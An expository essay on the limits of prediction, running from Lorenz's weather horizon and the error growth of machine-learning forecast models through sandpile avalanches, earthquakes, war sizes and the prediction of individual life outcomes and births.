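In ordinary chaos, by contrast, every tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by the same amount, so there is no final limit. Lorenz (1969) used his own model in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* to estimate that individual cumulus clouds can be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

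ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) states that the sum is finite if the energy spectrum E(k) falls less steeply than k^(−3). At exactly k^(−3), each halving adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. The atmosphere's spectrum follows roughly k^(−3) at scales above about 400 kilometres and k^(−5/3) only below that. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines equations for a two-dimensional flow with a k^(−5/3) spectrum at the scale of weather systems, where k^(−3) would fit both theory and observations better.

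Leung and colleagues reply that earlier work found the slope of the spectrum matters much more than the choice of equations. They also tested the k^(−3) case. In Lorenz's model, each halving added about 0.97 times the previous gain, which is too close to 1 to tell whether there is a limit. In a direct simulation of a two-dimensional flow, the ratio was about 0.85, which would make the limit about 6.5 times the first term. So even this spectrum may have a finite horizon, but it would be much longer.

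For two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow, mathematicians have proved that the error at any time T is at most the starting error multiplied by a factor L(T), so a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. This seems to contradict Lorenz. Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by showing that, when the energy spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), L(T) grows without limit as a model includes finer scales, unless the model reaches the scale at which viscosity smooths the flow.

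In air that scale is about a millimetre. If the first five days in the table belong to eddies 10,000 kilometres wide, the k^(−2/3) formula gives about a tenth of a second for eddies a millimetre wide. Beyond that point there is no absolute limit to the forecast, because better precision could keep extending it, but each further doubling or so would add only about a tenth of a second.

Detailed simulations support the idea that small errors spread to larger scales, but they show a more complicated route than eddies disturbing larger eddies. According to Selz and Craig, tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds and can make the cloud pattern unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. Gravity waves and air flowing out of the storms spread the errors over larger areas. The errors then grow with the large weather systems and reach planetary scale after about two weeks.

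Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the small-scale route dominates only if starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. For now, errors in the large-scale starting state matter more. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that such errors dominated forecasts of two winter storms. Leung found in a doctoral thesis that the k^(−3) range strongly damps the fast growth of small errors, so global models may not show this growth until they resolve features a few kilometres across.

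### Testing the horizon with machine learning

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, seemed to break the two-week limit on weather forecasts using GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next to extend the forecast. They ran it from 732 start times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error.

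With these adjustments, the average error after ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to match the following 32 days, still had some skill after 33 days. Finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that such starting states exist and leave open whether anyone could find them in time.

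It is also unclear whether these states describe the atmosphere or only suit GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim used them in Pangu-Weather, a different neural network, the error fell by at most 21%, four days into the forecast. They conclude that some adjustments corrected errors in the starting data and others compensated for GraphCast's faults. If GraphCast lacks the fast error growth of the real atmosphere, an accurate month-long forecast would not be evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

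Selz and Craig tested this kind of error growth in six machine-learning models, including GraphCast. They ran five forecasts with each model from starting conditions that differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model with 2.5-kilometre cells, the variance in the winds grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly in areas of rain. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth. Differences grew quickly in GraphCast and some others, but they were spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain, and they stopped growing at less than a tenth of the expected level. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor. They conclude that the fast growth was numerical noise and that none of the models reproduced the real process.

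The explanation may lie in the training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied a simple system that Lorenz designed, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times made good forecasts but showed no fast error growth. Training on every variable at every step produced networks that showed this growth, but their forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times as large.

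Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, followed the same pattern. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously, forecasts remained useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps, and small errors grew much faster with the shorter steps. This evidence is weaker because the 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to reach the same date, so the errors it makes at each step have more chances to build up. Its fastest error growth also did not always occur where it was raining, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call it the real butterfly effect. The simple system provides better evidence because networks given only the slow variables generally kept their slow error growth even with the shortest steps.

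Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that networks trained on coarse data learn the average effect of small scales on large ones without simulating the small scales. This is similar to replacing the fast variable y with its average effect on x. It could explain why the forecasts are so good, but it also means that we can infer little about the true limit of predictability from slow error growth inside such a model.

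Coarse data also seem to hide some of the atmosphere's irreversibility. Friction and mixing erase differences between states, so running a physical simulation backward quickly magnifies any error. Yet a network that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained to predict earlier weather gave useful predictions for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the same type of network trained to predict later weather.

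There is less agreement about newer models designed to produce many possible forecasts. Chen and colleagues found that errors moved from small to large scales in all four models they tested, as expected, but that the models reproduced fast early growth at small scales poorly. At 400 kilometres, three of the four began with about as much variation as ECMWF's model, where variation was already at its maximum. Their variation had no room to grow, so the comparison at that scale could not show whether they would amplify a tiny error correctly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest the Mori–Zwanzig formalism as a starting point for restoring the lost effects through memory and random terms.

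### Weather and climate

Lorenz's horizon limits forecasts of day-to-day weather, but some features of the atmosphere can be predicted further ahead. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day three years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. In 1975 Lorenz defined weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at one moment, and climate as the statistics of its states over a long but finite period.

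Lorenz also distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. One forecasts how the statistics will change over time, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The other estimates how they would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide, without predicting when or whether those conditions will occur.

Seasonal forecasts depend on slowly changing parts of the system, especially sea surface temperature. If warm and cold seas produce different weather statistics, a forecaster can predict those statistics for as long as the sea temperature is predictable. ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and reports skill beyond two weeks for carefully chosen quantities. But Lorenz argued that averages, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a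 hundred.

Slow changes make the effect of carbon dioxide harder to measure in a model. If the state of the ocean makes the next decade predictable, that decade is not a fair sample of the long-run climate, so the simulation has to run for longer. A system can also have more than one possible climate under the same conditions, and chance may determine which one occurs. In experiments with rotating dishes of water, some systems have one set of long-run statistics and others have several. Lorenz thought the Earth might stay in an ice age or a warm period for a long time before switching to the other, but he did not know whether it does.

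A climate prediction requires the correct average effect of clouds and eddies, but not the exact position of every storm. Averaging over decades removes most of the irregularity of the weather, but an error in a cloud scheme that pushes the temperature in the same direction every day will remain.

Such an error may also appear only when the climate changes. Lorenz gave the example of a formula that uses the Earth's temperature to predict how much sunlight the planet reflects. Modellers had to fit it to observations from a warm period, so it might be wrong for an ice age. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise a similar concern about using neural networks trained on coarse data for long-term climate prediction. They note that simplified models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to changed conditions.

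## Self-organized criticality and the forecasting of large avalanches

Long-run averages are easiest to estimate when no single event contributes much to them. In some systems, a few huge events make up most of the total, so even the average can be hard to estimate. A sandpile is the standard model of such a system.

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the sandpile model in 1987 as an example of self-organized criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems to reach, without tuning, a state with events of all sizes. *Avalanche activity noises in sandpile models* (Chhimpa and Yadav, 2025) gives the rule. Each cell of a square grid holds some grains. A cell with four or more grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost. Each step adds one grain to a random cell, and the next step begins only after all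 toppling has stopped. The topplings that follow one added grain are called an avalanche.

Here a grain lands on the centre of a 3×3 grid:

```
before    grain added   step 1    step 2    step 3
2 3 1     2 3 1         2 4 1     4 0 2     0 1 2
3 3 2     3 4 2         4 0 3     0 2 3     1 2 3
1 2 3     1 2 3         1 3 3     2 3 3     2 3 3
```

The centre topples first, followed by the cells above it and to its left. These two cells each pass a grain to the top left corner, which topples last. The avalanche has four topplings, and four grains fall off the grid. If the bottom middle cell had started with three grains instead of two, the avalanche would have had eight topplings.

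When the pile holds few grains, avalanches are small and rarely reach the edge, so grains build up until avalanches often reach the edge and carry grains away. The pile therefore settles near a density at which each toppling sets off about one more on average. An avalanche can then stop at once or cross the whole grid, and the sizes roughly follow a power law, so multiplying the size by ten divides the frequency by about the same factor each time, up to a limit set by the size of the grid.

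Some coarse quantities in this pile are very predictable. On a large grid, the density settles at 2.125 grains per cell. The average avalanche size can be calculated because, in the long run, one grain must leave for each grain added. A grain moving at random needs on the order of L² moves to leave a grid with L cells on a side, and each toppling moves four grains, so the average number of topplings grows as L². Deepak Dhar derived the exact formula in 1990. For a 100×100 grid, it gives about 366 topplings per added grain, although more than half of the added grains cause none.

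The distribution of sizes is harder to calculate. Physicists have predicted that the probability that exactly n cells topple is proportional to n^(−5/4), but their argument assumes that waves of toppling shrink in a regular pattern, and simulations contradict this. *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite* (Bou-Rabee, 2026) proved that even on an infinite grid, an avalanche stops with probability 1. Earlier work had shown that the average radius of these avalanches is infinite.

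### Averages that do not settle

The average event size can be infinite even though every event is finite, if large events are common enough. *Scale invariant avalanches* (Ramos, 2011) compares two power laws for sizes s between one and a billion. The last row of the table follows from the same formulas.

| | Frequency proportional to 1/s | Frequency proportional to 1/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanches below 1,000 | 33% | 99.9% |
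| Avalanches from 1,000 to a million | 33% | 0.1% |
| Avalanches above a million | 33% | 0.0001% |
| Average size | 48 million | 20.7 |
| Share of the total from avalanches above a million | 99.9% | 33% |

In the right-hand column, a third of the total comes from one avalanche in a million. Someone who records 1,000 avalanches will probably see none of these and will typically calculate an average of about 9. A record of a million avalanches typically gives about 16. The estimate keeps rising as the record gets longer, and nothing in a short record shows that the estimate is too low.

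Suppose the chance that an event exceeds size s is proportional to s^(−α). If α is above 2, the error in the average of N independent events shrinks as 1/√N, as it did for gas molecules. If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, and the error shrinks only as N^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.5, making the estimate ten times as accurate takes 1,000 times as many events, compared with 100 times as many when α is above 2. If α is below 1, the average is infinite too. With α = 0.5, the sum of a long record is on average only about twice its largest event, however many events it contains.

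Real events have a maximum size, so their true average is finite. But a record has to include several events near the maximum before its average settles, which could take many centuries for earthquakes or wars.

### Computing where the sand ends up

Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, points out that researchers use "predictable" in two senses. It can mean that a computer can find the final state of a fully known pile faster than by simulating each toppling, or that someone can forecast large avalanches from observable signs, such as the density or the time since the last large avalanche.

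The answer to the first question depends on the number of dimensions. Moore and Nilsson's *The Computational Complexity of Sandpiles* gives a shortcut for a single row, where a cell topples when it has two grains and passes one to each side. In the row 0111121110, the cell with two grains is in position 6, and the empty cells are in positions 1 and 10. Toppling never moves the centre of mass, and the avalanche leaves one empty cell, which must therefore be in position 1 + 10 − 6 = 5. The final row is 1111011111, which would take 20 topplings to reach by simulation. *Sandpile Prediction on Undirected Graphs* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) later gave a method that solves a whole row in time proportional to its length, and a fast method for branching networks without loops.

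Moore and Nilsson showed that the problem is P-complete in three or more dimensions, like predicting rule 110. They proved this by showing how to build a computer out of sand. A line of cells that are each one grain short of toppling acts as a wire, because toppling the first cell topples all the others in turn. A junction of two wires acts as an AND gate if it is two grains short, because it topples only when both wires deliver a grain, and as an OR gate if it is one grain short. Wires also have to cross, which is easy in three dimensions because one can pass over another.

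Nobody has found a way to make signals cross in a sandpile on a flat grid, or a fast parallel method for predicting the sandpile. *How hard is it to predict sandpiles on lattices?* (2019) lists the original two-dimensional sandpile as an open case. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson have since solved a similar problem in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026), for a grid on which each cell copies the majority of its four neighbours. Cristopher Moore had conjectured in 1997 that this rule has a fast parallel algorithm. They made signals cross by encoding 0 and 1 in the time at which a signal arrives. This method may not work for sandpiles, because the final pile is the same whatever order the cells topple in.

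The same freedom can make simulation faster, because the final state depends only on how many times each cell topples. In *Fast simulation of large-scale growth models*, Friedrich and Levine (2010) estimated these counts for related models from a smooth approximation and then corrected the errors, without computing all the states in between.

These results concern the worst case and assume that the state of every cell is known. If the next grain's landing site is also known, a computer can simulate one avalanche on a modest grid very quickly. Nobody knows the state of every part of a real pile or a geological fault, so forecasters have to rely on a few measurements.

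### Signs of a large avalanche

Many researchers have argued that such measurements can't help, because at the critical point any small avalanche might grow into a large one. Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy tested this with a real pile in *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008). They dropped steel beads 4 millimetres wide, one at a time, between two vertical glass plates and photographed the pile after every drop. The experiment lasted more than 310 hours and 55,000 drops, and the pile held about 3,300 beads on average. They measured the size of an avalanche by the number of beads that moved.

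Large avalanches, with more than 100 moving beads, occurred about once every 26 drops, at nearly random times. But the packing of the beads tended to become more disordered over the 50 drops before a large avalanche. Ramos and colleagues therefore turned on an alarm whenever the average disorder was higher than it had been 50 drops earlier. 62% of the large avalanches occurred while the alarm was on, as did 64% of the very large ones, with more than 316 moving beads.

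These figures make the forecast look better than it was, because the alarm was on 51% of the time. An alarm switched on at random for the same share of the time would have covered about 51% of the avalanches. A drop had about a 4.7% chance of causing a large avalanche when the alarm was on and a 3.0% chance when it was off. Adding a second alarm for the 12 drops after each large avalanche raised the success rate to 65%, with an alarm on half the time. The experiment is good evidence that large avalanches are not completely unpredictable, but the forecast was weak.

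Shah calculated how well different signs predict large avalanches in a simpler model, the directed sandpile, in which grains only move downward. A cell with two grains topples and passes one to each of the two cells below it. One strategy uses the time since the last large avalanche. A large avalanche drains the region it crosses, making another unlikely there for a while, so the forecaster can switch the alarm off. When Shah applied this strategy to a narrow vertical strip of the pile, the results were the same for piles 144, 256 and 400 rows tall, and the theory implies that the advantage persists in an infinitely large pile. When the strategy covered avalanches anywhere in a wide pile, it beat chance by only about one percentage point, because large avalanches in distant regions are independent and the last one gives almost no information about the next.

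Shah's other strategy is to turn on the alarm when the pile holds more sand than usual. Its advantage over chance shrinks as L^(−1/4), where L is the height of the pile in rows, so the advantage halves when the pile is 16 times as tall. This happens because density is self-averaging. It varies little in a large pile, which makes it easy to predict but nearly useless as a warning. If the pile's width grows as √L, typical fluctuations in density shrink as L^(−3/4), while the excess density needed to change the odds of a large avalanche shrinks only as L^(−1/2). With 10,000 rows, the typical fluctuation is about 0.001 and the excess needed is about 0.01.

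### Density and the edge of the pile

In the Manna model, density is an excellent warning sign of a large avalanche. When a cell has two grains, it topples and sends each one to a randomly chosen neighbour. *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile* (Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak, 2026) simulated grids with 32, 64 and 128 cells on a side, dropping 500 million grains on each to develop forecasts and another 500 million to test them. On the largest grid, an avalanche counted as extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings, which happened about once in 380,000 drops.

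The forecasts were evaluated by AUC, which is the probability that a forecast gives a higher score to a random state from just before an extreme avalanche than to a random ordinary state, with ties counted as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

| Cells on a side | Density alone | Density and centre–edge contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.954 | 0.985 |
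| 64 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| 128 | 0.974 | 0.996 |

The second sign is the difference between the amount of sand in the middle and near the edges. The middle is usually fuller, and the difference tends to be larger before an extreme avalanche. To check whether this difference is predictive independently of density, Orzechowski and colleagues compared only states with the same number of grains. The difference then had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, while density had an AUC of 0.5 by definition. They suggest that an avalanche in an overloaded centre has farther to go before it loses sand at the edge, but have not tested this explanation.

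For this purpose, the two numbers contain most of the useful information in the microstate. On the largest grid, forecasts based on them were as good as those from a neural network given all 16,384 cells. On the smaller grids, the network's forecasts were slightly better.

Even with an AUC of 0.996, most alarms can be false, because AUC does not depend on how rare the events are. On the largest grid, the share of extreme avalanches missed and the share of ordinary states that set off an alarm added up to about 6%. If each were 3%, the alarm would be on for about 11,000 drops for every extreme avalanche. It would be useful for ruling out most drops, but it would not identify the one that sets off the extreme avalanche.

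The models differ partly because their avalanches have different maximum sizes. In the directed pile, each cell topples at most once per avalanche. Shah explains that this limits avalanches to sizes that normal changes in density barely affect. In the Manna model, cells can topple many times, and the biggest avalanches occur only when the pile is overloaded. *Universal predictability of large avalanches in the Manna sandpile model* also finds that the predictable events are larger than the power-law range. The most predictable of these are of little practical interest because, as Shah notes, they become exponentially rare as the grid grows.

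The original sandpile seems harder to forecast. Shah reports that Sapozhnikov, Shapoval and Shnirman (2024) could use past avalanche sizes to predict sufficiently large events in big Manna piles, but not in Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld's. Orzechowski and colleagues have not tried their contrast measure on the original model. Two self-organized critical systems with power laws can therefore differ greatly in how predictable they are.

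### Power laws with other causes

A power law in event sizes does not show that a system is self-organized critical, because a process with no slow loading, thresholds or critical state can also produce one. Suppose an event starts at size 1, doubles in size at each stage, and has a 50% chance of stopping before the next. Half of all events reach size 2, a quarter reach size 4, and an eighth reach size 8, so the chance of reaching size s is about 1/s, which is a power law.

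A shared influence can also produce a power law. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* describes simulations of 128 neurons that all responded to one slowly changing hidden variable. Over a wide range of settings, the sizes and durations of the bursts of activity followed power laws, and were related to each other in the way that researchers often treat as further evidence of criticality.

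Ramos makes a related objection, that people apply the theory too freely. Avalanche sizes in the original sandpile follow a power law close to 1/s, where s is the size, but many of the systems researchers group with it have much steeper power laws. Ramos argues that these systems are less critical and should be more predictable. A slow build-up and sudden release, and a return to the same state after a disturbance, would be better evidence of self-organized criticality than the distribution of sizes alone.

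### Earthquakes

Earthquakes fit the sandpile picture fairly well. Tectonic plates load faults slowly, and the faults release the stress in seconds. The Gutenberg–Richter law states that earthquakes become about ten times as rare with each additional unit of magnitude. The energy released rises about 32-fold per unit, so the chance of exceeding a given energy falls as a power law with exponent α of about 2/3. The number of earthquakes above magnitude 7 is therefore fairly steady, at about 15 a year worldwide, but the total energy released varies widely. The magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 released as much energy as about 5,600 earthquakes of magnitude 7.

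Long-run rates are useful for building codes and insurance. If a region has a large earthquake once a century on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. But sisma's *Why Earthquakes Resist Prediction, and What Seismology Offers Instead* (2026) reports that, according to the US Geological Survey, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, where a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. Early warning systems detect an earthquake only after it has started, giving people seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking arrives.

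Two well-known cases show that apparent patterns in earthquakes are unreliable. In 1975 Chinese officials evacuated many people from Haicheng before a large earthquake, mainly because of a strong series of smaller ones. The following year an earthquake in Tangshan killed about 240,000 people, and no such series preceded it. At Parkfield in California, moderate earthquakes had come about every 22 years, and the Geological Survey expected the next by 1993, but it came in 2004.

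Forecasts work best for aftershocks. The standard model, ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), treats every earthquake as a possible trigger for others. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σᵢ K e^(a(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over every earlier earthquake i, which had magnitude Mᵢ and occurred at time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude included, and K, a, c and p are constants fitted to past data. A larger earthquake raises the rate more, and the effect fades with time. The model can give a good estimate of the number of aftershocks next week, but it uses the same probability distribution for the magnitude of every aftershock, so it cannot predict which of them will be disastrous.

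Machine learning has not clearly improved on this. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) cites comparisons on several earthquake catalogues in which purely neural models did not consistently beat ETAS, and proposes building the known laws into the networks. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) found that, with one more parameter for the spread, ETAS passed a test of how well it allowed for unusually high counts. It also warns that a comparison can mislead if the standard model was fitted to a different version of the catalogue.

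Other researchers are using machine learning to look for warning signs. TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* that grouped small earthquakes into families. The small earthquakes became more clustered and concentrated weeks to months before some large earthquakes, but not others. IsraelInfo's *ИИ разглядел скрытые предвестники крупных землетрясений* attributes the work to the German research centre GFZ and adds that the Geological Survey still does not expect to predict earthquakes in the foreseeable future. As with the bead pile, the value of such a sign depends on how often it also appears when no large earthquake follows. The fairest test is to publish forecasts in advance and score them later, as the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability does.

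### Wars

The sizes of wars have an even heavier tail. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that deadly conflicts become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. New wars started about once every two years, and their timing was consistent with random onsets at a constant rate. For the larger wars, the chance of exceeding a given number of battle deaths fell with α of about 0.53, so multiplying that number by ten reduced the chance by about 70%. Because α is below 1, the largest wars dominate the total, and the two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in the record.

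The "long peace", the absence since 1945 of a war between great powers on the scale of the world wars, could be due to chance, though some scholars credit nuclear weapons, trade or democracy. Long gaps between rare events are common even when the risk never changes. If wars on that scale started at random once every 60 years on average, the chance of none in any given 80 years would be about 26%. Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk of war and found that both the violence of 1914–1945 and the calm that followed were fairly ordinary. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

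The risk may have changed despite that result, because a change is hard to detect in a short record of rare events. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used the full range of war sizes in the same data, instead of concentrating on the largest, and found evidence that wars became less deadly from around the middle of the twentieth century. Their method gains information from the smaller wars, which are more numerous, but it assumes that these are informative about the largest ones.

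It is also unclear whether wars are self-organized critical. Simple escalation could produce the same distribution. If deaths double at each stage of a war and the war has a 69% chance of reaching the next stage, α is 0.53, without any build-up of tension between wars. A build-up might give some warning before a major war, but in the escalation model a war that will kill millions starts out exactly like one that will soon end.

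## Social totals and individual lives

Most yearly totals in a society are far steadier than deaths in war, because no single event accounts for much of the total. In the 1830s, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet pointed out that the numbers of births, marriages and crimes changed little from year to year, although nobody could predict who would marry or commit a crime. In France, for example, 6,988 people stood trial for serious crimes in 1826, 6,929 in 1827, 7,396 in 1828 and 7,373 in 1829.

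Averaging explains part of this. If each of France's 32 million people had the same tiny, independent chance of ending up in court, the yearly number would have varied around its mean of about 7,170 with a standard deviation of √7,170, or about 85 (1.2%). But averaging does not determine the mean. If hunger had doubled everyone's chance of committing a crime, the total would have been just as steady at about 14,300. The mean stays the same from year to year only if laws, policing, prices and habits stay much the same.

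The actual standard deviation of the four French totals is about 247, nearly three times what independent chances would produce. Four years is a short record, but it suggests that most of the variation came from influences many people shared, such as food prices or the zeal of prosecutors. In the 1870s the economist Wilhelm Lexis made similar comparisons for other statistics and found that the ratio of boys to girls at birth was one of the few that varied as little as independent chances would imply.

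### Predicting one family's future

A steady total is little help in predicting any one person's life. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well researchers could predict individual outcomes through a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. The 160 teams received up to 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest.

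The score was R², the proportion by which a model reduces the average squared error compared with predicting the same average value for everyone. A perfect model scores 1. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, give the best results:

| Outcome when the child was 15 | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Material hardship in the household | 0.23 |
| Child's grades | 0.19 |
| Child's grit, eviction, caregiver's job training | 0.05 to 0.06 |
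| Caregiver's layoff | 0.03 |

Even an R² of 0.19 makes the typical error only 10% smaller than predicting the average for everyone would, since √(1 − 0.19) is 0.9. A benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many teams. Three described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

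The six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained thousands of models for each of 484 outcomes in the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much more predictable, including height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Measures that combined several survey answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the others. This difference is consistent with the idea that combining answers cancels some of the noise, even within one person's life.

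### Why the predictions failed

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the survey recorded about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part of the error, called irreducible error, is the variation in outcomes among people with identical survey records. The second, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A survey record is a macrostate that covers many different lives, and the irreducible error comes from the differences it leaves out. This error is irreducible only for a given set of survey questions, and is unrelated to computational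 irreducibility.

The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella had a predicted grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but her father died, her mother became depressed, and her actual average was 1.50. The survey omitted other facts. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school when her home life was unstable. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. Hennessey had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option, which did not distinguish a distant relationship from one with physical fights.

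These explanations came after the fact, and 40 interviews can't show how often a similar event leaves a child's grades unchanged. But splitting the error into learning error and irreducible error helps explain why more data may not help much. Adding families reduces only the learning error. Adding questions reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because there are more combinations of answers to learn about. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, the number of combinations is 2¹²⁹⁴², far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

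Researchers can predict a group's average accurately even when irreducible error limits their predictions for individuals. Breen and Seltzer (2026), in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, studied 121,000 American men born in 1910. College graduates lived nearly three years longer on average than men with only an elementary education. But predictions of individual lifespans from education, income, race and the other facts in the 1940 census had an R² of only 0.013. If lifespans within a group have a standard deviation of eight years, the average for 10,000 men has a standard error of about a month.

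### Who will have a child?

Larger datasets have not solved the problem. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All teams could use a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Twelve teams also worked with government registers covering all 5.9 million residents in the age group.

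The F1 score in the table combines the first two rows and has a maximum of 1.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new parents the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| Best F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 score from a few demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 score | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The survey's advantage is smaller than it looks, because new parents made up 22% of its sample and only 15% of the register population. When the organizers corrected for this, the survey score fell to 0.63. But the survey asked people whether and when they planned to have children, and a model using only those answers scored 0.64 on the original sample. The register model improved little with data on more than 100,000 people, so a lack of cases was not the main problem.

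The last row comes from a simulation in which age, partnership and plans were fully known, but conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure involved chance. The best models performed well below this ceiling. Some of the gap must come from missing information or imperfect methods, and some probably comes from chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

Language models have not yet closed the gap. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues converted the Dutch registers into written summaries of six million lives and trained a model called Cruijff on them. It predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the summaries included predictions from a conventional model based on decision trees. In the competition, a language model trained on life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the best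 tree-based model.

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, had more success with timing. They trained a language model on the histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted the type of the next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional model. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. This is a real improvement, but some of these events are easy to predict, such as the end of military service, which almost always follows its start.

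### Forecasting national births

If chance in individual lives were the only source of uncertainty, national births would be very predictable. About 880,000 people in the Dutch age group had a child during the three years. Independent chances would make this number vary by less than 0.2%, even allowing for the two parents that most births add to it.

Actual births vary much more. The Netherlands had about 169,000 births in 2020, 179,000 in 2021 and 168,000 in 2022, a rise of 6% followed by a fall of 7%. Independent chances would change a yearly total of this size by only about 0.2%. Many couples must have changed their behaviour at the same time, in ways that did not cancel out.

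Over longer periods, changes that affect many people at once can make an official forecast badly wrong. In 2010 the trustees of the US Social Security system assumed that the birth rate would settle at 2.0 children per woman. By 2023 it was about 1.6. American demographers made the opposite mistake in the 1940s, when they expected low birth rates to continue and failed to predict the baby boom.

Total population is easier to forecast than births, because most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born. Errors for different countries also partly cancel in the world total. In 1957 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. The US National Research Council found in 2000 that past UN projections for individual countries were off by an average of 4.8% after five years and 17% after thirty.

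### Hit songs in parallel worlds

People also influence one another directly, which can make a total unpredictable even when outside conditions are identical. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this in 2006 with Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds" and showed them how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

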